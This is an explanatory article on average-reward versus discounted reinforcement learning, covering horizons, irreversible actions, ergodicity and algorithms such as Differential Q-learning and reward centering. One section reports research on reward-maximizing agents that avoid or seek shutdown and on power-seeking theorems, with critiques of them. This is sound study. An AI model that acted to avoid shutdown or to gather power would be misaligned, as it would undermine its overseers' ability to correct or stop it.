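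The sizes of the rewards matter too, as the data centre shows, and so do the probabilities. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a family of worlds in which the best policy is to keep trying for an unlikely outcome. In one version, an agent loses 1 point each time it begins a series of coin tosses. Twenty heads in a row lead to a state that gives 1 point a step forever, while any tails sends the agent back to the start, where it can give up 1 point to try again or stop for good. The agent needs about a million attempts on average. An average-reward agent plays, since its average will be 1 instead of 0. A discounting agent plays only if its effective horizon is longer than about 1,050,000 steps, although this world has only 21 states. Every extra head required adds one state and doubles the horizon the agent needs.

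Allamigeon and colleagues also prove an upper limit. In a world with *N* states, whole-number rewards no larger than *W* in size, and transition probabilities that are all fractions with denominator *M*, the critical effective horizon is at most

1 + 4 × W × M^(N−1) × (the number of ways to choose half of N + 1 items, rounded down)

For the 21 states and the coin, the limit is about 3 trillion steps, far above the true value of about a million. But the factor M^(N−1) in the limit cannot be improved, because the true value grows at that rate in the coin-toss family.

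If chance plays no part, a much shorter horizon is enough to secure the best average. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Zwick and Paterson that 8WN³ steps are always enough, where N is the number of states and W is the maximum size of a reward. With 21 states and rewards no larger than 1, that is about 74,000 steps. Settling the finer ties can still require a horizon that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of states.

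These are worst cases. Dewanto and Gallagher estimated the critical discount factor in a small grid-navigation task at about 0.83, which corresponds to a horizon of only six steps. In three families of test worlds, they found that the critical discount factor did not vary in a simple way with the number of states and the size of one of the rewards.

### Turning an average-reward problem into a discounted one

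A programmer who knows any upper limit on the Blackwell discount factor can solve an average-reward problem by picking a γ above that limit and using standard methods for discounted rewards. The resulting policy is Blackwell optimal and therefore earns the highest possible average. Many such reductions work only in special cases, such as worlds without chance or worlds in which every policy has a bounded mixing time. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove a limit that needs no assumptions about how the states connect. It requires only a finite number of states and actions, and rewards and probabilities that are fractions. Allamigeon and colleagues trace the first limit on the critical discount factor to Andersson and Miltersen, who derived one in 2009 for a class of two-player games that includes these one-agent problems.

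In principle, then, discounting can reproduce the choices of an average-reward agent in any world of this kind, but only with an enormous horizon. For the coin-toss world, Grand-Clément and Petrik's formula gives an effective horizon of about 10¹¹⁵² steps. Linear programming can handle this in a reasonable time because its running time depends on the number of digits in γ rather than the length of the horizon, but methods that work through the horizon step by step cannot. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent such a γ, since the largest number below 1 that it can store corresponds to a horizon of about 10¹⁶ steps. The limit of 3 trillion steps from 2026 is much lower, though still far beyond what a learning agent could use directly.

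A learning agent also lacks the information that the formulas need. Naik and colleagues stress that the critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which an agent cannot know beforehand. (Whether this is a reason to give up discounting is a separate dispute.)

A single γ can work for any finite number of tasks. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this to training in which each reasoning problem is a task of limited length. Each problem has a critical discount factor below 1, so the largest of them is also below 1, and any γ between that value and 1 works for every problem. If two policies solve a problem equally often, such a γ favours the one that finishes sooner on average. With infinitely many tasks, there may be no such γ. For example, if the left-or-right task came with longer and longer loops, its critical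 values would approach 1, and no single γ would be high enough for all of them.

A programmer who will accept slightly less than the best average needs a much shorter horizon. Zurek and Chen describe a 2022 reduction by Wang and colleagues that applies when the best average is the same from every starting state. It uses the *span*, the gap between the highest and lowest differential values under the best policy. If γ = 1 − ε/span, the effective horizon is span/ε, and a policy that is optimal for γ falls short of the best average by at most ε.

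This formula connects the two horizons. A discounting agent has to look far ahead if it can start far behind or if the improvement it might miss is small. In the data centre, the old equipment starts 1,010 points behind and the improvement is 0.01 a minute. Dividing 1,010 by 0.01 gives 101,000 steps, within half a per cent of the exact threshold of 100,500.

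## What changes when some actions cannot be undone?

An average-reward agent will accept any finite loss in return for a lasting gain and refuse any finite gain that brings a lasting loss. For example, if a program cooling a data centre burns out a compressor that nobody will replace, it receives less reward at every later step, which lowers its long-run average.

### Which states stay within reach

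In *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, Yu and Heidt (2026) classify environments by whether an agent can recover from its mistakes. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment.) In a *communicating* environment, an agent can get from any state to any other by some choice of actions, though this may take time and luck. Temperature control in a data centre is an example, since an overheated room can cool down again. A *weakly communicating* environment may also have states that the agent leaves for good whatever it does, such as the steps of a start-up routine.

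In both cases the best achievable average reward is the same from every starting state, because an agent in a poor region can travel to the best one, and any reward it loses on the way does not affect the long-run average.

*Multichain* environments are the general case, in which a policy may settle into any of several regions and never leave. Here the word means environments that are not even weakly communicating, so some moves between regions are one-way. Yu and Heidt mention a robot that goes down a slope too steep to climb back up, or that permanently damages its parts on a rough route. The best average reward the agent can achieve now depends on its current state, so the single number r̄ becomes a function, r̄(s).

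One Bellman equation is no longer enough. The best policy has to satisfy an equation for averages and an equation for differential values:

r̄(s) = the maximum, over all actions, of E[r̄(s′)]

r̄(s) + v(s) = the maximum, over the actions that achieve the maximum above, of E[R + v(s′)]

The equation for averages depends only on where an action leads, not on its immediate reward. It rules out any action that lowers the expected future average before the agent compares immediate rewards. In a weakly communicating environment, it rules out no actions, so only the ordinary Bellman equation is needed.

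### A gamble with no way back

Suppose a machine earns 1 point per step. It can take a gamble, only once, that pays an extra 100 points immediately but has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the machine. A broken machine earns 0 points forever.

If the machine never gambles, its average is 1. If it gambles, its expected average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. The bonus does not affect either average, so an average-reward agent would refuse the gamble even if the bonus were a million points.

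An agent with γ = 0.99 accepts the gamble. From the next step on, a working machine is worth γ/(1 − γ) = 99 discounted points, so a 1 per cent chance of losing them is an expected loss of 0.99 points, against a bonus of 100. The expected loss exceeds the bonus only if γ/(1 − γ) is more than 10,000, which means an effective horizon of more than 10,001 steps. Similarly, an episodic agent gambles unless more than 10,001 steps remain.

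No bonus is large enough to make the average-reward agent take the gamble, but only because the damage is permanent. If someone repaired a broken machine after *T* steps on average, the long-run average would be 1 with or without the gamble, and the agent would choose by comparing differential values. The expected loss from the gamble would be *T*/100 points. With an average repair time of 9,000 steps, the agent would take the 100-point bonus. With 11,000 steps, it would decline 100 points but accept 111.

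The agent will still take an irreversible risk if doing so raises its expected average reward. Suppose a successful gamble also raises the machine's earnings to 1.02 points a step forever. The expected average is then 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01, so the agent gambles.

### Shutdown as a permanent state

A designer can model shutdown the same way, as a state the agent never leaves. Whether the agent avoids that state then depends on the reward the designer assigns to it.

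In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) consider idealized agents that no real computer could run, and define death as the point after which an agent receives no observations and takes no actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids any action that leads to certain death if its rewards are all non-negative and some alternative has a value above zero, but seeks death if its rewards are all negative.

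Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 is enough to reverse the agent's behaviour. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change behaviour, but here the reward for death stays at 0.

The same reversal happens with average reward. The data-centre controller that loses 1 point a minute has an average reward of −1. If shutdown is permanent and gives 0 reward, an average-reward agent prefers to be off. If the designer instead gives 10 points a minute for operating and still subtracts 1 for electricity, the average becomes 9 and the agent avoids shutdown. Both reward schemes rank controllers that run forever in the same order.

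A designer could try to make the agent indifferent to shutdown by giving the shutdown state the same average reward as running, say 9. But if a software update then raised the running average to 9.01, the agent would give up any finite amount of reward to reduce the probability of being shut down.

If the operators always switch the program back on after maintenance, shutdown is only a pause. A single pause puts only a finite amount of reward at stake, so it does not affect the agent's long-run average.

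### What most reward functions favour

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) considers many reward functions for an environment whose states, actions and transitions stay fixed. A policy is *average-optimal* if it achieves the highest possible average reward from every state.

Suppose an agent must settle permanently in one of three states: switched off, idling in room 1 or idling in room 2. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. In two of them, being off has the highest reward. In the other four, one of the rooms does, so the best policy is to stay on. With 999 rooms and 1,000 different rewards, shutdown would be best in one of every thousand assignments.

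Turner proves a general version of this. Each policy produces a long-run pattern, the share of time the agent spends in each state. If one set of patterns contains a copy of a smaller set with the states relabelled, then for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The theorem also requires that these patterns share no states with any other pattern that could be uniquely best. So average-optimal policies tend not to settle in any one resting state. A robot might still cross the middle of a room on its way elsewhere, but it cannot pass through permanent shutdown, so it tends to avoid that state.

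Turner illustrates this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but not its score. In one position, if the player goes left, a ghost kills them and the game stays on its final screen forever. The other directions keep thousands of long-run patterns available, so they are better under most reward functions, including many unrelated to scoring points.

The thesis defines *power* as the best reward an agent could go on to earn, averaged over a range of reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two resting states has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two random numbers. Staying on usually gives an agent more power in this sense, although Turner constructs an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Turner also claims that such agents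 would seek nearly all available resources, but explicitly calls this speculation. The argument for it is informal: an agent with a million dollars and two years can reach many more final states than one with a thousand dollars and two months.

The theorems for average reward assume a finite environment that the agent observes completely, and they require one set of options to contain an exact copy of another, which irregular randomness can prevent. They also count every permutation of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this last problem "designer neutrality". In the data centre example, if all running states have negative rewards and shutdown has zero, most permutations move the zero to a running state and so favour staying on. But a designer who wants to penalise electricity use would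 naturally choose the original rewards, under which the best policy is to shut down.

Another objection is that the theorems describe optimal policies, while training produces something else. Thorstad distinguishes the function that training rewards from what a trained system learns to pursue internally, which may involve much more complicated processes. Turner acknowledges that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and has since come to see the focus on optimal policies as misleading. Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their results cover many decision-making methods, including some that learn, as long as changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the choice to other outcomes. This answers the narrow objection about optimality, but the results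 are still based on counting possible parameters, and they don't address which ones a designer would choose or which goals training would produce.

For average reward, the theorems are best read as describing the objective. They show that, under many reward functions, an unlimited horizon can make permanent shutdown much worse than continuing to operate, but not that a system trained on this objective would learn to avoid shutdown.

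### Learning which actions are final

Many average-reward learning algorithms have guarantees only for environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes. Two papers from 2026 extend these guarantees to multichain environments, where recovery may be impossible. In both papers, an action that the agent can take only once is hard to learn about.

Yu and Heidt's basic algorithm first divides the environment into regions within which the agent can move freely, plus states that it only passes through. In each region, a form of Q-learning estimates the best average reward the agent could earn by staying there. A second learning process then determines whether to stay in each region or leave through one of its exits. For the machine with the gamble, staying in the initial region gives an average of 1 and leaving through the gamble gives 0.99, so the algorithm stays, and the bonus never enters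 the comparison. Yu and Heidt prove that the algorithm converges to the best average from every state. Because it can perform poorly before it converges, they add two variants that improve its rewards during learning.

These algorithms need a map of which states can follow each action, but they do not need to know probabilities or rewards in advance. Yu and Heidt suggest that an agent could in principle learn the map by exploring. They note that this may take several runs, because one continuous run may not visit every relevant region. A simulator can provide those runs, even if many simulated machines break, but a single real machine cannot learn what follows a fatal action and then go back to use that knowledge.

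In *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2026) instead improve a policy by making small adjustments to its action probabilities. In states the agent keeps returning to, their formula adjusts each action's probability according to the action's differential value. In states the agent will eventually leave for good, it uses the long-run average reward that the action leads to. Their method needs no map, but it considers only policies that give every action some probability, and its result is guaranteed only relative to other such policies.

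That restriction matters a great deal when an action can be fatal. Suppose the machine can take its gamble at every step. A policy that gambles with any fixed probability above zero, even one in a billion, is certain to break the machine eventually, so its average is 0. The best policy never gambles and averages 1. All the policies that Lee and Ryu's method searches tie at 0, so their formula gives no reason to make gambling less likely. Neural networks often have the same restriction because, as Lee and Ryu point out, a standard output layer called a softmax gives every action a probability above zero.

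Experience can also mislead an agent about fatal risks, because an agent that is still learning has survived so far. Martin and colleagues study AIXI, an idealized agent that can learn any computable environment, and prove that the longer it survives, the closer its estimate of the probability of death on its current course gets to zero, whatever the true probability. It may still believe that actions it has not taken would kill it. Behdin and colleagues raise a similar concern that deployed systems may treat rare and extremely harmful events as impossible.

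### One life and many lives

A one-off gamble with a 1 per cent chance of breaking the machine gives an expected average reward of 0.99. Of every hundred machines that take the gamble, about 99 will average 1 and one will average 0, so no machine averages 0.99.

A reward process is *ergodic* if the average over many lives at one moment equals the average over time within a single life. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, show how these averages can differ with the example of a delivery robot. The robot earns 100 points for each delivery, minus 1 for each time step. The safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. The direct route takes 10 steps and earns 90, but each trip carries a 1 per cent chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The direct route therefore averages about 89 points a trip, more than the safe one.

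A robot that always takes the direct route makes 100 trips on average before someone destroys it, and it earns an expected 8,910 points over its lifetime. The safe route earns 4 points a step for as long as the robot keeps going, and its expected total overtakes the direct route's after about 1,900 steps. Comparing long-run averages gives the right answer here, because the safe route averages 4 points a step and the direct route averages 0.

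In other cases it does not help. Baumann and colleagues describe a game in which a player starts with 100 points and bets some fraction of them on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50 per cent to the bet, and tails takes away 40 per cent. A player who always bets everything gains 5 per cent a round in expectation, but one head and one tail, in either order, multiply the player's points by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

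| Rounds | Expected points when betting everything | Median points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110.25 | 90 |
| 10 | 163 | 59 |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.5 |

A few players win enormous amounts, which keeps the expected value high, but almost every player is ruined. If a player bet a quarter of the total each time, the total would grow by about 0.6 per cent a round in a typical run. Average-reward learning does not find this policy, because its objective takes the expected value over all possible runs before taking the limit over time. Baumann and colleagues report that PPO, a widely used training algorithm, also learned policies that lost points.

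Researchers have tried three remedies. One learns a transformation of the running total, so that gains and losses at different levels of wealth become comparable. Another adds the growth rate within a single run to the objective. The last makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode, so that the effects of repeated losses build up. All three have produced better policies in this game, but researchers have applied them only to fairly simple environments.

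This still leaves open how an agent should treat a gamble that happens only once. In the coin game, a long life contains many tosses, and their proportions even out. The machine's gamble decides its whole future in a single draw, so later time cannot average out the result. An agent that maximizes the expected average would trade a certain average of 1 for an even chance of 3 or 0, because the gamble's expected average is 1.5. Half the machines that made this choice would earn nothing forever. To refuse this trade, the agent needs an explicit aversion to risk or a limit on the damage it may do.

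### Judging an agent from where it stands

Irreversible events also make the average reward a questionable measure of a deployed system's performance. Its operators see only one run and cannot restart the system to see how another would have gone. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that a high average may be mostly due to the agent's luck in ending up in a rewarding region.

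In one thought experiment, an agent's first action, made with no information, decides its future. Going left leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays rock. Going right leads to endless games of Go against a strong opponent. An agent that happens to go left will get a higher average reward than one that goes right, even if the agent that went right is much better at learning.

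Elelimy and colleagues propose *deviation regret* instead. A deviation is a systematic change to an agent's policy, such as choosing differently in one situation or following some fixed policy throughout. Deviation regret is

the average, over *t* = 1 to *T*, of (the expected return from the agent's situation at step *t* with the change − the expected return from there without it)

Each return is a discounted sum over a chosen number of steps. If the regret approaches zero or becomes negative for every deviation in some set, the agent does at least as well as those deviations would have done in the situations it actually met.

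For example, suppose an agent can stay or switch between two states. Staying gives a reward of 2 per step in the starting state and 1 in the other, and each switch gives −10. With γ = 1/2, staying forever is worth 4 in the starting state and 2 in the other. An agent that has already switched should stay where it is, because switching back is worth only −10 + 4/2 = −8. A comparison with the best possible life would keep penalizing it for having left, whereas deviation regret evaluates only what it does from its current state. The best choice still depends on the horizon, and the agent should switch back once γ exceeds 11/12.

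Elelimy and colleagues trained PPO on a simulated swimmer for 50 million steps without resets. In all ten runs, the agent improved at first but could no longer swim well by 20 million steps. The researchers saved copies of each agent's network during training and estimated how much reward the best copy would have earned from situations the agent reached later. After the collapse, the best copy almost always did better than the current agent. A falling average reward would also have revealed the failure, but the regret showed that the same network could have represented a policy that avoided it.

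The measure has two drawbacks. Elelimy and colleagues accept that it cannot rank agents, because two agents will usually meet different situations. It also barely penalizes fatal mistakes. After the machine breaks, every policy earns 0, so the agent's regret at every later step is 0 too. With a fixed discount factor below 1, the regret from the gamble itself is finite. The average regret over *T* steps therefore approaches 0 as *T* grows, even though the agent's long-run average reward is 0.

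Estimating deviation regret from a single life brings back the problem of exploration. Elelimy and colleagues' method reweights the agent's rewards according to how likely the altered policy would be to take the same actions. Their proof requires the agent to take every action with at least some fixed probability at every step. If one of those actions can destroy the agent, an agent that meets this condition will eventually destroy itself.

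## Should discounting be dropped, and can agents learn without it?

Average reward and discounting can favour different choices, so the designer of a continuing task has to decide between them. Naik and colleagues argued in 2019 that discounting fails to define a goal for agents that cannot represent every policy, which includes most realistic agents. A table with a row for every state is impossible when the state is a camera image, so programmers use *function approximation*, in which a neural network or a simpler formula with adjustable weights computes values or action probabilities. An agent that uses function approximation has to find the best policy that its network or formula can express.

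### When no policy is best

An optimization problem needs a set of possible solutions and a number that scores each one. In an episodic task, the solutions are policies and the score is the expected total reward in an episode. The usual definition of discounted optimality doesn't give each policy a single score. It calls a policy optimal if its discounted value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. This gives only a partial order, because one policy may be better than another in some states and worse in others, in which case neither ranks higher.

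This does no harm when the agent can represent every policy, since Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that a single policy is best in every state. With function approximation, the agent may be unable to represent that policy.

Suppose a cooling program's world alternates between two states, X and Y, whatever the program does. Its network cannot tell them apart, so it has to behave the same way in both. A low fan speed earns 1 point in X and nothing in Y. A high speed earns nothing in X and 1.1 points in Y. With γ = 0.9:

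| Policy | Discounted value from X | Discounted value from Y | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.50 |
| Always high | 5.21 | 5.79 | 0.55 |

The low speed is better from X and the high speed is better from Y. Choosing at random doesn't help, because making the low speed more likely always raises the value from X and lowers the value from Y. The program therefore has no best policy under this definition, whereas the high speed gives a higher average reward.

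### Turning many values into one score

One fix is to score each policy by a weighted average of its discounted values over the states, but the choice of weights needs a justification. Naik and colleagues object to putting all the weight on the starting state, because an agent in a continuing task may never see that state again and its first steps would count for too much. With arbitrary weights, someone would have to tell the agent which states matter, because the rewards do not contain that information.

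The natural choice is to weight each state by the share of time the agent spends there. An agent that starts in a state drawn at random in these proportions has an expected reward of r̄ at every later step, so

weighted average of discounted values = r̄/(1 − γ)

For the two fan speeds this gives 5.0 and 5.5, ten times their average rewards. A different γ would multiply both scores by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. The discount factor has dropped out of the objective, and what remains is the average reward. Naik and colleagues note that the same is true of any other way of discounting by delay, as long as the weights have a finite sum. (Hyperbolic discounting, whose weights shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the delay, does not meet this condition.)

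### One point now or two points later

In each state, discounting algorithms such as Q-learning pick the action with the highest estimated discounted return from that state. They do not maximize the weighted average of discounted returns over states, so they do not necessarily maximize average reward for every γ.

The left-or-right task described earlier shows the difference. The agent chooses between going left for an immediate reward of 1 and going right for a reward of 2 after five steps. Wan and colleagues (2021) used the same task and give the average rewards as 0.2 for left and 0.4 for right, so both loops must take five steps (1/5 = 0.2 and 2/5 = 0.4).

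The loops are equally long, so only the rewards within one loop affect the choice. The agent goes right only if 2γ⁴ > 1, which means γ must be above about 0.84. With a lower γ, it goes left forever and earns half of what it could.

With γ = 0.8, the two ways of using discounted values disagree:

| Policy | Discounted value at the fork | Discounted value averaged over the loop | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
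| Always left | 1.49 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Always right | 1.22 | 2 | 0.4 |

On the right-hand loop, the fork is the state farthest from the next reward. The discounted value rises from 1.22 at the fork to 2.97 just before the reward arrives. The average over the loop includes these higher values, but an agent choosing at the fork compares only 1.22 for this loop with 1.49 for the other.

A γ of 0.9 would solve this task, but choosing a safe γ in general requires knowing the Blackwell discount factor, which depends on an environment the agent is still learning about. Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms for learning discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1.

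### What the argument leaves standing

The title of *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* is stronger than the paper's argument. The discounted value from the starting state gives every policy a single score, and a designer who faces a real interest rate or a fixed risk of shutdown may want that score. The objection that it overweights the agent's early life does not show that no such score exists. The abstract also limits the claim to the "usual formulation" of discounting.

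Average reward can also fail to rank policies. If a policy can settle into different regions from different starting states, its average reward can depend on where the agent starts. One policy may then have a higher average than another from one starting state and a lower average from a different one, so the policies are again only partially ordered. Naik and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state does not depend on where it starts.

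Their own footnote contains a more practical reply, which is that discounting can remain part of the algorithm even if average reward is the goal. An algorithm could estimate discounted values and adjust its policy to raise their weighted average over the states it visits. Because that average is r̄/(1 − γ), γ would not affect which policy is best. It would be a tuning parameter, like the step size, that affects only how quickly and reliably the agent learns.

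Common practice is a looser version of this. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) observe in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* that most leading algorithms maximize a discounted sum, while researchers usually judge the results by total or average reward. They call discounting a "crutch" for optimizing long-term performance. Discounting is useful because a shorter horizon usually makes learning easier. But these algorithms mostly choose actions greedily in each state, so setting γ too low can still change what they learn, as it does at the fork.

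Average reward is a better goal than discounted reward when a task has no end and there is no real reason to prefer early rewards. Whether an agent should use a γ below 1 to reach that goal is an empirical question.

### Three ways to learn an average

Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate, Q(S, A), of the value of each action A in each state S. After every step, it moves one entry towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. Updating an estimate from another estimate, instead of waiting for the later rewards, is called *bootstrapping*. An algorithm without discounting has to subtract the average reward from each reward and learn that average at the same time as the values.

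Anton Schwartz published the first such method, R-learning, in 1993. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, describe its two updates. After the agent takes action A in state S, receives a reward R and arrives in S′, the algorithm applies

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α × [R − R̄ + max Q(S′, ·) − Q(S, A)]

R̄ ← R̄ + β × [R + max Q(S′, ·) − max Q(S, ·) − R̄]

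Here R̄ is the current estimate of the average reward, "max" is the highest value of any action in that state, and α and β are small step sizes. The algorithm skips the second update when the agent tries an action that does not have the highest estimated value. Having to tune two step sizes is a known weakness, and Schwartz did not prove that the estimates converge.

Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar introduced *relative value iteration Q-learning* in 1998, with a proof. It keeps no separate estimate of the average reward. In the first update, it replaces R̄ with a function of the table, such as the entry for one chosen action in one chosen state. This works because a solution to the Bellman equation is still a solution after the same constant is added to every value. If that entry is lower than the average reward, the updates raise the whole table until the two are equal.

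The choice of reference entry matters greatly. Wan and colleagues tested the method on a program that manages ten servers. Customers arrive with priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and the program earns that many points for accepting one and nothing for turning one away. Accepting everyone earns about 2.2 points a step, and the best policy earns nearly 2.7. They tried all 88 table entries as the reference, with 30 runs of 80,000 steps for each setting. Entries for accepting an important customer when two servers were free worked well, while entries for situations with all ten servers free, which rarely occur, worked badly. Picking a good reference therefore requires knowing which situations a good policy leads to, which is much of what the agent is supposed to learn.

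Wan and colleagues' own method, *Differential Q-learning*, goes back to a separate estimate R̄ but uses the same error for both updates. The error is

δ = R − R̄ + max Q(S′, ·) − Q(S, A)

and the updates are

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + αδ

R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

where η is a positive constant. Suppose the agent at the fork goes left and receives its reward of 1. Its current estimates are 0.5 for going left, 0.2 for the best action in the next state and 0.3 for the average reward. The error is then 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.4. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the estimate for going left rises to 0.54 and R̄ rises to 0.32.

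Every change in the table changes R̄ by η times as much, so R̄ always equals η times the sum of the table's entries, plus a constant. If R̄ is too low, the errors tend to be positive, so the entries rise and R̄ rises with them until the errors cancel out. In effect, the whole table acts as the reference, which let Wan and colleagues adapt the earlier proof. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it keeps trying every action in every state, none of them far less often than the others, and that the step sizes shrink appropriately. In the server task, the method learned well over a wide range of settings for α and η.

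### Learning about one policy while following another

An agent that experiments collects some of its data from actions its best policy would not take. Learning about one policy from another policy's data is called *off-policy* learning. This complicates average-reward methods because a running average of the rewards measures the policy the agent is following, not the one it is learning about.

Wan and colleagues tested this at the fork by trying to estimate the average reward of a policy that goes left or right with equal probability and earns 0.3 per step. Their data came from a policy that goes left 90% of the time, so a running average of the observed rewards would settle at that policy's average of 0.22.

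The usual correction, *importance sampling*, multiplies each update by the probability of the action under the policy of interest divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. This ratio is 5 for going right and 5/9 for going left. Applying it to the running average makes the estimate even worse. Each lap contributes 0.9 × 5/9 × 1 = 0.5 from the left-hand reward and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 from the right-hand one, which gives 0.7 over five steps, or 0.14 per step. The reward of 2 arrives at a step where the agent has no choice, so the ratio there is 1, which does not correct for the agent being on that loop far too rarely. In *Reward Centering*, Naik and colleagues explain that, in general, the ratio corrects how often the agent takes each action in a state but not how often it is in that state.

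Wan and colleagues apply the same ratio to δ instead. Once the values and R̄ are right, the expected corrected error is zero in every state, so it no longer matters how often the agent visits each one. In their test, the errors in both the values and the average reward went to zero.

### Why convergence is hard to prove

Discounting makes convergence easier to prove. Suppose every estimate is within 10 points of the truth and γ = 0.9. One round of exact Bellman updates brings them all within 9 points, and the next brings them within 8.1. An update that always shrinks distances in this way is called a *contraction*. Without discounting, estimates that are all 10 points too high are still 10 points too high after the update. Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* that the average-reward update is not a contraction in any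 norm, or standard measure of distance.

Researchers therefore often measure errors by their span, which *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) defines as half the difference between the largest and smallest errors. An error shared equally by all the estimates has a span of zero. *A Non-Asymptotic Theory of Seminorm Lyapunov Stability* (2025) notes that a small span is enough for choosing actions, because a shared error does not change which action looks best.

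Even the span does not always shrink. In the three-state cycle, each update only passes the errors from one state to the next. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) proves that the span does shrink over several updates under two conditions. Each policy must eventually settle into the same kind of long-run behaviour wherever it starts, and every state must have some chance of leading straight back to itself, which the cycle's states lack.

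Recent papers use such tools to work out how fast the estimates improve. *Parameter-free Optimal Rates for Nonlinear Semi-Norm Contractions with Applications to Q-Learning* (2025) proves that when the successive tables from Q-learning are averaged, the expected error falls roughly as 1/√t after *t* updates, so halving the error takes about four times as many updates. The result covers both discounted and average-reward learning, and the step sizes can be set without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) analyses average-reward Q-learning with a modified span that, like the original, is zero only when all the errors are equal.

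Saha and colleagues obtain an equivalent rate for agents that choose among *options*, which are extended actions such as walking to the next doorway. They also correct the estimators and convergence rates in several earlier papers on ordinary average-reward Q-learning, so this part of the theory is not yet settled. Their algorithms update every state in each round, which works in a simulator but not for an agent that can only be in one state at a time.

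These results apply to values stored in tables. Tian and colleagues also analyze values that are weighted sums of known features, for a fixed policy. The number of samples needed depends on a condition number, which is lower when the process mixes slowly or the features barely distinguish the states. If the condition number falls to a tenth, most earlier bounds for average reward grow 10,000-fold, while theirs grows 100-fold, the same as with discounting. Their main algorithm samples from two independent runs of the environment, but they also give a version that needs only one. No comparable guarantee covers the neural networks that most current systems use.

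### Keeping the discount but subtracting the average

*Reward centering* combines the two approaches. The agent keeps a discount factor but subtracts its estimate of the average reward from each reward:

δ = R − R̄ + γ × max Q(S′, ·) − Q(S, A)

With γ = 1, this is the error in Differential Q-learning. With a lower γ, the subtraction removes most of r̄/(1 − γ), the part that all discounted values share and that otherwise dominates them.

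Naik and colleagues tested this on the server task with 50 runs per setting. They recorded the highest action value in the states that the agent met in the last tenth of training:

| γ | Common part for an agent earning 2.6 points a step | Value learned by ordinary Q-learning | Value learned with centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 13.0 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 26 | 26.6 | 0.12 |
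| 0.99 | 260 | 268 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 2,600 | 1,434 | 0.51 |

In the last row, ordinary Q-learning had apparently covered only a little over half the distance to the common part when training stopped. Its performance got worse as γ approached 1, but with centering it kept improving all the way to γ = 1 for a wide range of settings.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy in a continuing task unchanged, but it can disrupt learning. When Naik and colleagues shifted the server task's rewards by −8, −4, 4 or 8 points, ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently in each version, while Q-learning with centering behaved much the same across all of them. They saw similar patterns in three other small tasks, which involved moving a puck, balancing a pendulum and catching falling fruit. In two of these, they included tests with neural networks.

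Centering needs a good estimate of the average reward. In a chain of seven states, the target policy earned 0.25 per step, but the agent collected data with a different policy, which moved towards the richer end 70 per cent of the time. A running average of the agent's rewards settled at about 0.5. An error of 0.25 in the average shifts every discounted value by 0.25/(1 − γ), which is 25 points at γ = 0.99. Updating the average with the TD error δ, as Differential Q-learning does, gave a much closer estimate.

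Subtracting the average reward does not work in episodic tasks. If a robot loses 1 point at every step until it reaches a goal, the best policy is to get there quickly. Subtracting the average of −1 makes every reward zero, so no route is better than any other.

### Does it work in larger tasks?

In their 2025 experiments, Wan and colleagues tested four widely used deep-learning algorithms on 15 continuing tasks with simulated robots. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the final reward in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. Adding 100 points to every reward lowered the final reward in 59 of the 60, often severely.

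They then added reward centering, with ten runs for each setting. The table gives the average gain in reward, measured relative to how far the original algorithm beat random behaviour. The last column leaves out the swimming robot, for reasons that its effect on SAC makes plain:

| Algorithm | Average gain over 15 tasks | Average gain without the swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 28% |
| TD3 | 22% | 17% |
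| SAC | 158% | 7% |
| PPO | 9% | 7% |

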